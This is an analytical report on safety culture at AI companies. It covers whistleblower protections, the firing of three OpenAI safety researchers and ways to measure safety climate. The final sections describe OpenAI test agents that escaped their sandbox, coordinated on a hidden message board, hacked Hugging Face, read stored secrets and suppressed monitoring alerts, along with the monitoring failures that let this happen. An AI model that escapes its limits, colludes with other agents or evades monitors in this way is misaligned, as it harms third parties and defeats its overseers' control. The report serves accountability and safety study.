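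Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and pilot, thinks tests like this miss the main difficulty. In *Just Culture* (2007) he argued that recklessness is a judgment rather than a fact an investigator can find. People make that judgment once they know the outcome, and the same act looks worse if somebody died. He therefore thought it more useful to ask who draws the line between acceptable and reckless conduct than where the line is. A manager who set the impossible deadline, for example, has an interest in finding that the engineer was reckless.

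One of Dekker's examples began in December 1998 at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, where an airliner on its take-off run had to brake because another aircraft was being towed across the runway. Nobody was hurt. Air traffic control investigated and made its findings available, and a prosecutor then charged the controllers. According to Dekker, controllers filed about half as many incident reports in the following year. Their employer hadn't broken any promise, but it couldn't prevent others from punishing them.

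An AI company can answer Dekker's question, though imperfectly, by having a small panel decide these cases. One member would do the same work as the accused, one would come from another department and one from outside the company. The panel can judge the conduct before hearing how much harm followed. The accused should see the charge in writing and be able to appeal. This is slow and somewhat bureaucratic, but manageable for a company that dismisses a few people a year for safety or security violations.

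### OpenAI's exit terms and the "Right to Warn"

For years OpenAI discouraged former employees from criticising it in public. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing staff had to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance researcher, refused to sign and expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth.

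Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to employees' shares, though Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave the company such powers. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and released most former employees from the promise. The terms could have done harm even if OpenAI never enforced them, because the people best placed to describe a problem had a large financial reason to stay quiet.

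Employees also faced pressure outside their contracts. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research on the risks of advanced AI, and that OpenAI's communications and lobbying departments had growing influence over what they could publish.

That June, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, summarised it as a call to protect whistleblowers and abandon restrictive non-disclosure agreements. The letter asked companies for four commitments:

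- They would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by taking away financial benefits.
- They would provide an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a qualified independent organisation.
- They would let staff criticise the company openly if they protected trade secrets.
- They would not retaliate against staff who made confidential information about risks public after other channels had failed.

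The signatories thought ordinary whistleblower laws weren't enough, because those laws mostly protect people who report something illegal, and much of what worried the signatories was legal. Their last request is the hardest for a company to accept, because an employee would decide when the other channels had failed, and a mistaken employee could reveal a valuable secret or help an attacker.

### What California's law protects

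California turned some of these requests into law with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The act forbids developers of frontier models from retaliating against certain employees who report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Companies can't use a contract to prevent such reports, so a promise like the one in OpenAI's old exit agreement couldn't lawfully stop an employee from making one.

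If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel. It looks rather different from NASA's system:

| | Aviation reporting system | SB 53's internal channel |
|---|---|---|
| What to report | Anything the reporter thinks unsafe | A catastrophic danger or a violation of the act |
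| Who receives it | NASA, which can't punish anyone | The company, which must inform its directors at least quarterly |
| Protection | Confidentiality, and limited immunity for the reporter's own mistake | Anonymity and a ban on retaliation, but no immunity for one's own mistake |
| Answer | A first reading within about three working days | A monthly update on the investigation |
| Lessons for others | A newsletter and a public database | No duty to tell other staff |

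The act therefore helps someone who wants to report the company's misconduct, but does little for an engineer who wants to say "I left the permission checks off last night." It also covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An infrastructure engineer who notices a problem may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking. A company could extend its reporting channel to everyone, including contractors.

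SB 53 separately requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The definition includes a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An attack on another company's servers that hurts nobody might not qualify. If it doesn't, the act leaves out most of the near misses the industry could learn from.

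The public doesn't automatically see these reports either, because the act exempts them from the state's public records law. Nolan (2026) concluded in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. This is nearly true of incidents that stay inside a company, but when an incident harms people outside it, they can speak for themselves.

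### The three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in autumn 2026 tested how well people who speak to outsiders are protected. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had co-led an influential paper on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Jasmine Wang was a co-author. All three wanted AI companies to commit to keeping that reasoning readable, and had spoken publicly about their fears. Korbak had posted in September that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*.

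The fullest account of the firings is a Wall Street Journal investigation, which Hindustan Times ran as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's new model Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some had set messages to disappear in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. A week later OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them. They deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information.

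OpenAI says the researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reports that the company said on 1 October it had found a pattern of misconduct. After the researchers published a letter disputing this, OpenAI's research leaders replied that there had been a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. In the reply, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), they also said that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and would remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes.

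The researchers say OpenAI gave them different reasons, none in writing. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* sets them out:

- Korbak heard that it was because of how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had invited to investigate the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had assigned him to work with METR.
- Balesni heard that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, with the implication that he had leaked company secrets.
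- Wang heard that she had accessed an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her this access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and that she told the executive within minutes of opening a sensitive message by mistake.

OpenAI had reasons to be strict. The design of a leading model is worth a great deal to competitors, and police had recently arrested a man for allegedly bugging the company's meeting rooms, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Disappearing messages also destroy evidence of whether someone leaked. Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* acknowledges that a company may have legal reasons for not publishing what it knows about former employees.

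Critics answer that OpenAI no longer deserves the benefit of the doubt. Zvi and others recalled Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher whom OpenAI fired in 2024 for allegedly leaking. In Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, Aschenbrenner says he had earlier received a formal warning after taking security concerns to the board. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers speak out, took the new dismissals as evidence that self-policing is dangerous. David Robinson's resignation in the same weeks made people more willing to believe the worst. Korbak defended the disappearing messages as a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, and OpenAI said that the unapproved use of Signal wasn't its only reason for the dismissals.

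The public evidence isn't enough to tell whether the dismissals were justified. Wang's case is the most troubling because she describes an inadvertent violation that she reported immediately, which is almost exactly what aviation protects. OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself. If so, it must have had another reason for dismissing her, which it has not given publicly. If the reason was the email, OpenAI punished the kind of good-faith mistake it says it forgives.

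Dekker's question also applies to OpenAI, which wrote the policies, investigated the suspected breach, judged it and kept the evidence. That's normal for an employer, but it means nobody else can confirm that the researchers' advocacy played no part in their dismissal. Understanding AI points out that a company that had retaliated would also deny it, so employees learn little from the denial. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. Even a justified dismissal can cause this fear if the remaining employees can't tell what conduct to avoid. OpenAI could let an independent lawyer, acceptable to both sides, examine the evidence and publish only a conclusion.

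### When the hazard is itself a secret

In most safety disputes, an employee can describe the danger without giving away anything valuable. This dispute was harder because the researchers were worried about the design of the models. *Understanding AI* explains that Astra passes some information from later layers of its network back to earlier ones, so it can reason more before it writes each token. That seems to make the model more capable and its written reasoning less informative. An outsider assessing the danger would want to know how much of this looping the next model will do, and a competitor would want the same information.

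OpenAI had already published part of the answer in its system card for Astra, which reported a substantial decrease in how well people could monitor the model's chain of thought. Companies could follow the same principle with assessors by letting staff freely discuss what a model does and how well the safeguards work, but requiring approval to discuss how it is built. Anthropic similarly expects its staff to share information with METR's embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside the company, except in categories such as model architectures.

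This line protects secrets fairly well but doesn't cover cases where the architecture itself is the hazard. In those cases, a company could let a few named assessors see the design on its premises, under strict confidentiality. The assessors should be free to publish their judgement of the risk without the company's approval, even if they can't publish the details behind it.

Staff also need to know the rules before they talk to anyone. In their letter, the three researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Useful rules would name the approved channels, specify what staff may share in each, and name someone who must answer their questions within a day. The approved channel should keep its messages so that an innocent person can prove what they said, but the company's leak investigators shouldn't be able to read them without permission from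 someone independent. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes Wang's worry that employees will be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", and they would have good reason to be afraid if the security team monitored the auditors' channel.

If that also fails, staff in California can go to the state. Bonta's office has asked anyone with information relevant to its case against OpenAI to come forward, according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). SB 53 lists his office as a recipient, so the act protects a covered employee who reports a catastrophic danger there. It does not list METR or Redwood Research, the group Greenblatt worked for, so an employee who takes the same concern to them depends on the company's permission, although these groups may understand the concern better than the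 attorney general would.

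## Measuring a company's safety culture

Employees who speak out can tell the public a lot about a company, but they usually speak after something has gone wrong and describe only the part of the company they saw. Regulators, investors and the company's own board need ways to judge its safety culture that don't depend on somebody resigning. The methods range from a questionnaire that takes a few minutes to weeks of watching people work.

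### Surveys and maturity scales

A safety climate survey is the cheapest method. Dov Zohar, an Israeli psychologist, published an early and influential one in 1980, after trying it on workers in 20 factories. He asked, for example, how seriously managers took safety and whether working safely helped anyone get promoted. Safety inspectors ranked the factories separately, and their rankings broadly agreed with the workers' scores. In later versions, Zohar asked more about what supervisors do when work falls behind schedule, because employees learn their managers' real priorities when safety and production conflict.

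An AI company could ask its staff whether their manager would delay a launch over a problem they found the night before. It should report how many people answered as well as what they said. Suppose 60% of staff respond, and 85% of those say they are comfortable raising concerns. The true figure for all staff could be anywhere from 51% to 91%, depending on how the other 40% feel. Frightened people may be less likely to answer.

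Company-wide averages can also mislead. If 900 employees rate their managers 4.5 out of 5 on safety and the 100 who run the training cluster rate theirs 2, the average is still 4.25, even though those 100 may be the people whose silence is most dangerous. A company should therefore report results by team, combining very small teams so that nobody can work out who said what.

Managers can raise survey scores without changing anything else, for instance by running the survey just after a safety campaign or hinting that a bad result would hurt the share price. Staff who are angry about pay can also distort the scores by marking everything down. Even honest answers won't reveal the unspoken assumptions that Schein described.

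Maturity scales rate a whole organisation. The sociologist Ron Westrum distinguished three types by what happens to people who bring bad news. In a pathological organisation, managers punish them. In a bureaucratic one, managers mostly ignore them, and in a generative one, managers encourage them and act on the news. Patrick Hudson, a psychologist who worked with oil companies, developed this into a ladder with five rungs:

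- Pathological: people mainly care about not getting caught.
- Reactive: managers take safety seriously after each accident.
- Calculative: the company has many procedures and collects a lot of data.
- Proactive: people look for problems before anyone gets hurt.
- Generative: people at every level treat safety as part of their own job and expect surprises.

A group of managers can place their company on the ladder in an afternoon, but the descriptions make it obvious which rung is best, and managers have an incentive to choose a high one. It works better to have executives and engineers place the company separately, then discuss why they disagree. An AI company that publishes long risk reports could easily be on the calculative rung and think it was at the top. Researchers have rarely tested whether organisations on higher rungs have fewer accidents.

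### Documents, interviews and observation

Company documents are useful because most were not written to impress an assessor. A reviewer can check whether a model's safety review came before or after managers set the launch date, and how often managers postponed the deadline for fixing a known flaw. But the documents won't contain objections that people decided not to write down, and executives who expect a review can keep the minutes vague. The reviewer should choose which launches to examine and ask for documents written before the request.

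Interviews can fill some of these gaps. Questions about particular events work better than questions about attitudes, because inventing a convincing story about the last launch you opposed is harder than saying "safety comes first". Managers may try to pick or coach the interviewees, so the interviewer should choose names from a full staff list and include contractors and people who have left. Employees' fear of speaking is harder to overcome. If former colleagues of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed are now afraid to talk to outsiders, as Korbak says, an interviewer who hears no complaints there has learned very little.

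Observation takes the most time. When the IAEA's specialists assess the culture of a nuclear plant, they combine observation with questionnaires, documents, interviews and focus groups. They describe the culture they find before comparing it with the agency's standards. It helps to analyse each kind of evidence separately at first, because contradictions between the different kinds are informative. If the questionnaire suggests that people speak freely but no junior engineer speaks in any meeting the assessors attend, one of the two impressions is wrong.

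At an AI company, an observer could sit in on launch reviews and note whether anyone disagrees with the most senior person, and how that person reacts. People behave better when someone is watching, but it's hard to keep that up through months of tight deadlines, which is one argument for embedding assessors in the company.

### How well climate scores predict accidents

Of these methods, the climate survey has the most evidence behind it. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) pooled earlier studies and found that employees' knowledge and motivation were most closely related to how safely they behaved, while the group's safety climate was most strongly associated with accidents and injuries. In the paper's model, climate affects employees' knowledge and motivation, which affect how safely they behave, and that behaviour affects how many get hurt.

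However, many studies of this kind compare a survey with injuries that happened before it. Workers who have just seen a colleague lose a finger may rate their managers badly because of the accident. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, therefore separated the studies by which came first. When researchers measured a group's climate and then counted later injuries, the correlation was −0.24. When the injuries came first, it was −0.29. (Zero would mean no relationship, and −1 a perfect one, with better climates always going with fewer injuries.)

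Earlier injuries predicted safety climate slightly better than safety climate predicted later injuries. Beus and colleagues called the difference very small, and it could easily be chance, since each figure rests on only about ten results. They also note that an earlier analysis by Sharon Clarke found the opposite, with climate correlating at −0.33 with later injuries and −0.22 with earlier ones, though she had mixed the views of individuals with those of groups. Climate and injuries probably influence each other, so a poor score after an accident doesn't show that poor culture caused the accident.

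A correlation of −0.24 is also weak for judging a single company, because climate scores then account for only about 6% of the variation in injuries. If climate scores and injury rates both followed bell curves, a workplace with a better climate score than most would still have about a 42% chance of having a higher injury rate than most.

The true relationship may be somewhat stronger. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit suggesting that employees fail to report up to two-thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses. If people in bad climates report fewer of their injuries, as Edmondson's hospital study would suggest, those workplaces look safer than they are.

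Some survey questions predict injuries better than others. Employees' ratings of managers' commitment to safety correlated at −0.30 with later injuries, fairly consistently across workplaces. Better ratings of safety procedures went with slightly more injuries (+0.19), but that figure comes from four small results and may not reflect a real relationship. In a survey of American rail workers, Morrow (2009) examined three aspects of safety climate and found that the tension between doing the work and doing it safely was most strongly related to how safely workers said they behaved. An AI company with room for only a few questions should ask what managers do under pressure rather than how good the policies are.

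A safety culture score should leave out questions about how dangerous the work is. These questions are common in safety climate surveys, and including them makes the link between scores and past injuries look stronger. But an oil rig is dangerous even if its managers are excellent. Similarly, an AI company that trains more capable models than its rivals could score worse on such a question because its work is more dangerous, even if it is managed well.

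Survey results also go out of date. Beus and colleagues found that climate scores predicted injuries less well when researchers counted injuries over a longer period. A rising score doesn't prove that people have changed what they do, either. *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship* describes a survey of manufacturing employees at the start of a safety programme and again a year later. Changes in climate scores correlated with changes in behaviour at 0.56, but the correlation was not statistically significant. A company that announces better survey results after a scandal should show what its staff now do differently.

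All this evidence comes from workplaces where the people answering the survey are the ones who get hurt, often in minor accidents. An AI researcher who skips a check mostly endangers strangers. Minor injuries can also be a poor guide to disasters. BP's Texas City refinery exploded in 2005 after years of improving injury rates. The research gives AI companies a good reason to run climate surveys, but nobody can use the results to forecast a catastrophe.

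### Why a clean record proves little

The number of serious accidents a company has had is an unreliable substitute for measuring its culture. Beus and colleagues point out that a workplace with no injuries may be safe or may just not have been running long enough for one to occur.

Suppose a company's true rate is one major accident every three years, with accidents happening at random. The chance of going *t* years without one is e^(−*t*/3), so the company has about a 51% chance of having no major accidents in two years. Ruling out that rate with 95% confidence would take about nine years without a major accident (3 × ln 20), when the chance falls to 5%.

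Going *n* years without an accident rules out only rates above about 3/*n* accidents a year. Two years without an accident, for example, are compatible with a true rate of 1.5 accidents a year.

Even a short record without accidents is some evidence of safety. Suppose an investor thinks a company is equally likely to be a dangerous one, which has an accident every three years on average, or a safer one, which has one every 30. After two years without an accident, the investor should raise the probability that the company is the safer kind from 50% to about 65%.

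Waiting nine years isn't practical for an AI company, because the systems change too quickly. OpenAI hadn't released its first GPT model in 2017, nine years before its agents attacked Hugging Face. An accident rate for the models of 2017 would be almost useless for judging those of 2026.

Industries with very strict standards can't rely on their safety records either. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposed that AI developers should have to show regulators that their risks are below a fixed limit. It cites nuclear power, where reactor designers must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years. Proving that from a single reactor's record would take about 30,000 years without core damage, so engineers argue from the design and from tests of its parts. Under the proposal, AI developers could also offer evidence about their safety culture, information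 security and capacity to respond to emergencies.

On shuttle flights before the Challenger disaster, hot gas had damaged seals in the booster rockets without destroying the shuttle. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the disaster, thought NASA should have treated the damage as a warning. An AI company whose agents have escaped a sandbox several times without hurting anyone is in a similar position.

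Near misses provide evidence faster because there are more of them. If the company in the example has 100 near misses for every major accident, it should have about 33 a year, and it would probably notice a real fall by half within a year or two. This works only if staff keep reporting the same share of near misses and the ratio of near misses to accidents stays roughly the same.

### The AI Safety Index

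The best-known attempt to grade AI companies is the *AI Safety Index* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, has published it since 2024. The latest edition, from July 2026, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. The institute gathered public documents and sent each company 35 questions. Seven outside experts then graded the domains they knew about, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the domain grades.

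| Company | Overall grade | Score (A = 4.0) | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C− |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

Small differences in these scores mean little. OpenAI scored 0.02 below the 2.3 needed for a C+, though one line of the text gives it a C+. With so few graders, a slightly higher score from one expert could have changed the letter grade.

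One of the four governance indicators comes close to measuring culture. It assesses whether employees feel they can safely report concerns, based on leaders' behaviour, outside evidence and past incidents. The experts found that several companies' whistleblowing policies were better than their track records. They criticised Meta most, which had a reasonable policy but was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

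The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that relying on what it can document may lead it to undervalue safety culture, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. Its method also rewards companies for publishing more. One indicator records whether a company answered the institute's survey, and only five of the nine did. Another records whether the company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, which is a policy position and doesn't measure what happens when an engineer finds a flaw. Mistral, which lets users download and modify its models, came last. It said the framework didn't suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

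The experts also received their evidence on 3 June 2026, so their grades do not reflect the attack on Hugging Face in July or anything OpenAI did afterwards.

The specific findings are more useful than the grades because anyone can check next year whether the companies have fixed the problems. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and some of OpenAI's external testing ended only after staff had been using the model widely inside the company. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear which internal body could halt a launch without the executives' agreement.

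### Europe's Code of Practice and proposals for audits

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI deals with culture directly. Under Measure 8.3, companies that sign the safety and security chapter promise to promote a "healthy risk culture". The Code gives examples of what would indicate one:

- Leaders explain the company's safety framework to staff.
- Staff can challenge decisions about risk.
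- The people who assess risks have enough independence, and incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking.
- Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns and know how to do it.
- People use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on what they report.
- The company reminds staff every year of its whistleblower policy and doesn't retaliate against those who go to the authorities.

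METR (2025) gave risk culture its own heading in an outline of the kind of safety framework the Code asks for.

The list is good, especially the part about whether people use the channels, because most companies can point to a channel. But its items are only examples, with no pass mark for the survey and no minimum number of reports, so a company can emphasise whatever makes it look best. The Code is also voluntary, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a company can show it complies with the EU's AI Act in other ways. The European Commission's powers to request information and get access to models were due to start on 2 August 2026. The measure will probably matter only if officials use those powers to ask for the actual survey results.

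An audit would go further, because someone outside the company would examine the evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes that auditors examine the whole company as well as its models, since a model can cause harm before any customer uses it. Auditors would see governance records, interview staff and check how the company allocates its computing power. Checking the allocation at OpenAI could have settled whether its Superalignment team got the 20% it was promised.

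The proposal has four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, in which auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, which Brundage and colleagues want the leading companies to reach soon, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on the company's statements. At the top level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to carry out audits at the top two levels.

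Auditors can have bad incentives too, particularly if the company they audit chooses and pays them. Brundage and colleagues propose requiring auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and the industry. They would also standardise the terms of engagement so that companies can't look for a more lenient auditor, and they call for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits.

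They count safety culture among the things that change slowly and need only a periodic deep assessment, with extra reviews after major events such as a serious incident. That schedule may be too relaxed. Beus and colleagues concluded that safety climate shifts after injuries, and it seems likely to shift after a controversial dismissal too. An auditor should have the right to repeat the staff interviews when a company fires people who work on safety or breaks up their team.

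### Indicators an outsider could request

A board member, large investor or regulator can ask for useful evidence before a full audit system exists. They should get at least two years of figures, with the definitions the company used, because a company can halve its reported incidents just by redefining "incident".

| What to request | A bad sign |
|---|---|
| Every safety stop or launch delay in the past year, and who started it | There were none, or only executives started them |
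| Climate survey results by team, with response rates | The company gives only an average, or executives score far higher than engineers |
| Near-miss reports per 100 staff and contractors, and the share that led to a change | Reports fall while outsiders find more incidents |
| The share of serious incidents that outsiders discovered first | The share is rising |
| The time from a serious alert to a decision by someone who could stop the work | Nobody measures it, or the slowest cases took days |
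| Known safety flaws past their original repair deadline | The number is growing, or managers keep moving the deadlines |
| Each time leaders overruled safety staff, with the reasons | Nobody keeps a list, or somebody wrote the reasons after the launch |
| What happened to the people who raised the last ten serious objections | Most have left or no longer work on safety |

A company could manipulate any of these figures. The share of incidents that outsiders discovered first is among the hardest to fake, because the outsiders have their own records.

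## How OpenAI missed warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble three times in the seven weeks before the attack, and each time the work continued or soon restarted. The record of how OpenAI handled these warnings is unusually detailed for an AI company, but almost all of it comes from OpenAI.

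### What staff knew and when

In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (26 August 2026), OpenAI traced the problem to training runs in May. The agents were supposed to work separately, many of them without internet access. By 26 May they were leaving messages for each other on a shared internal server, and some had accessed the internet without permission. Around that time "an internal team" saw an agent using the message board and some of the forbidden internet access. OpenAI hasn't identified the team or said whether the team told anyone else.

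OpenAI continued training after the sighting in late May. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), bases its chronology on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. According to the talk, on 11 June OpenAI began training a "highly persistent" model that could also read the agents' messages. This model apparently later led the attack. If somebody had acted on the sighting, OpenAI would have had about two weeks to remove the message board before the model could learn from it.

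On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity inside OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to agents taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and found that the agents were using the message board and the server behind it to move around the network. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test. OpenAI hasn't published their reasons. The staff may have expected agents in a hacking test to hack, and so taken the alert as a sign that the test was working normally, even though the activity was in OpenAI's own network.

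A week later the agents overloaded the server and it stopped working. On 5 July responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt it and reported the flaw to the software's maker. The leaders handling the incident did not know the message board existed or understand why the agents' communication mattered, although responders had identified the board eight days earlier. The rebuild wiped the messages, but only as a side effect, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post published the same day as the technical report.

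The tests resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC that night, agents reached the internet again, and by the end of 8 July they had a new message board. They attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July without anyone at OpenAI noticing.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken in. The next day OpenAI asked it, as a customer, whether the attacker had obtained any of OpenAI's data. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alert, this time about agents breaking into OpenAI's own systems. Nearly three hours later the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. Two hours after that, one of them created an administrator account.

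While cleaning up on 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack, and had found the name of OpenAI's server during its own investigation. OpenAI learned from this, a week after the attack ended, that its agents were probably the attackers.

### What the published accounts leave out

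OpenAI invited two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. They identified about 1,200 agents that had used the message board and about 700 that joined the attack. But OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). That period begins on the day the tests resumed, so it excludes all three warnings. METR and Redwood spoke to staff and read about 1,300 transcripts, but they were studying the agents' behaviour. The public has only OpenAI's own account of the human decisions made in May, June and early July.

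OpenAI was also slow to mention two of the warnings, the sighting in late May and the alert on 27 June. Willison's chronology of the Black Hat talk includes the message board and the server failure but neither of these warnings, so someone relying on it would have thought that OpenAI noticed nothing until the server failed. Both warnings appear in the technical report three weeks later.

Several questions remain open:

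- Did the team that saw the internet access in May report it, and to whom?
- Did the on-call staff on 27 June know about the May sighting, and did they think they had the authority to stop the test?
- Who approved the restart on 7 July, and did anyone object?
- What instructions did OpenAI give the agents? Forlini notes that the company didn't publish the prompt.

OpenAI judged its own response differently in its technical report and its blog post. In the technical report it wrote that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* called this verdict careful. In the blog post OpenAI wrote that the signals "should have" done so, and that weaknesses in how it responded to early warnings and passed them on had contributed to the incident. The blog post's wording is an admission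 of fault, while the technical report's could describe bad luck. OpenAI said in both that it was still reviewing how it had responded.

### A technical lapse

Part of the explanation is technical. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in a third party's software. OpenAI's training had also taught them bad habits by sometimes rewarding agents for finishing tasks in unauthorised ways.

The test itself made matters worse. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and its creators had said that some might be impossible. OpenAI still gave its agents enormous amounts of reasoning time to try them. Those 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Before the run, somebody with a security mindset could have asked what a very persistent agent does with an impossible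 task. OpenAI already had an example in its records from 8 May, when an agent attacked the shared server after OpenAI accidentally gave it a task that required the internet.

OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on these tests. OpenAI says the current version of these monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It had a good reason to turn off the filters that block hacking, because it wanted to measure everything the models could do, but that reason doesn't apply to monitors, which don't block anything.

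It is also doubtful that the monitors would have been enough. OpenAI improved its monitoring for this kind of behaviour by studying the incident, so a test on the same incident overstates how well it works. Someone also has to act on an alert. On 27 June, people received an alert, correctly worked out what the agents were doing, and let them continue.

The technical faults explain how the agents got out and why nobody noticed them between 8 and 19 July, but not how OpenAI responded to the earlier warnings, when detection worked.

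### A failure of incident response

An ordinary failure of incident response explains most of the sequence better. One group saw agents reach the internet during training, another saw agents move through the network during a test, and on 5 July the leaders saw a compromised server. Anyone who had all three facts would have known that OpenAI's agents kept getting around their restrictions and were helping each other do it. No published account shows that anyone had all three.

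OpenAI gave a similar diagnosis. It wrote that such behaviour does "not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories", and that responding to it can require people from several specialist teams. Its plan included clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who may stop a run, which suggests that the old rules were unclear.

On 5 July, the responders mistakenly treated the incident as a break-in by outsiders. They did most of what a break-in requires, including closing the security hole, changing the credentials and warning the vendor. Those steps work against an intruder who has left, but these intruders were OpenAI's own agents, and the company restarted them two days later. It had trained their model while the old message board existed, so erasing the board did not erase what the model had learned from it.

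The decision on 27 June is harder to explain this way, because the responders that day knew about the message board and the movement through the network. They judged that it wasn't serious enough to stop the test. Stopping probably wouldn't have disrupted much, since this was an internal test and not a product launch, so even a small chance of real harm would have justified it. Perhaps they thought the chance was close to zero, or that somebody else should make the decision. Agents had also been misbehaving for a month by then with no visible damage, and NASA came to accept faults on the shuttle under similar conditions.

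### California's case against the culture

On 16 November 2026 the California Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. In his complaint he gives a simpler explanation for the attack, that it was the predictable result of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". Bonta alleges that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, assured the public that it tested its models under strict control, and then used an environment with exploitable flaws to test models it knew were dangerous. He also alleges that it broke its own internal policies and continued despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak.

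Besides the Hugging Face attack, the complaint describes unauthorised access to code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases with health information. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* adds that Australian government websites were among the alleged targets in June. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. He says OpenAI answered his subpoenas mainly with material it had already published and a few dozen redacted messages.

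California wants the court to declare OpenAI a public nuisance, order it to change its practices and make it give up any profits from those practices. It also wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted one violation for each of the 80 or so times OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents, the two named defendants would together owe about $400,000, so the other remedies matter far more.

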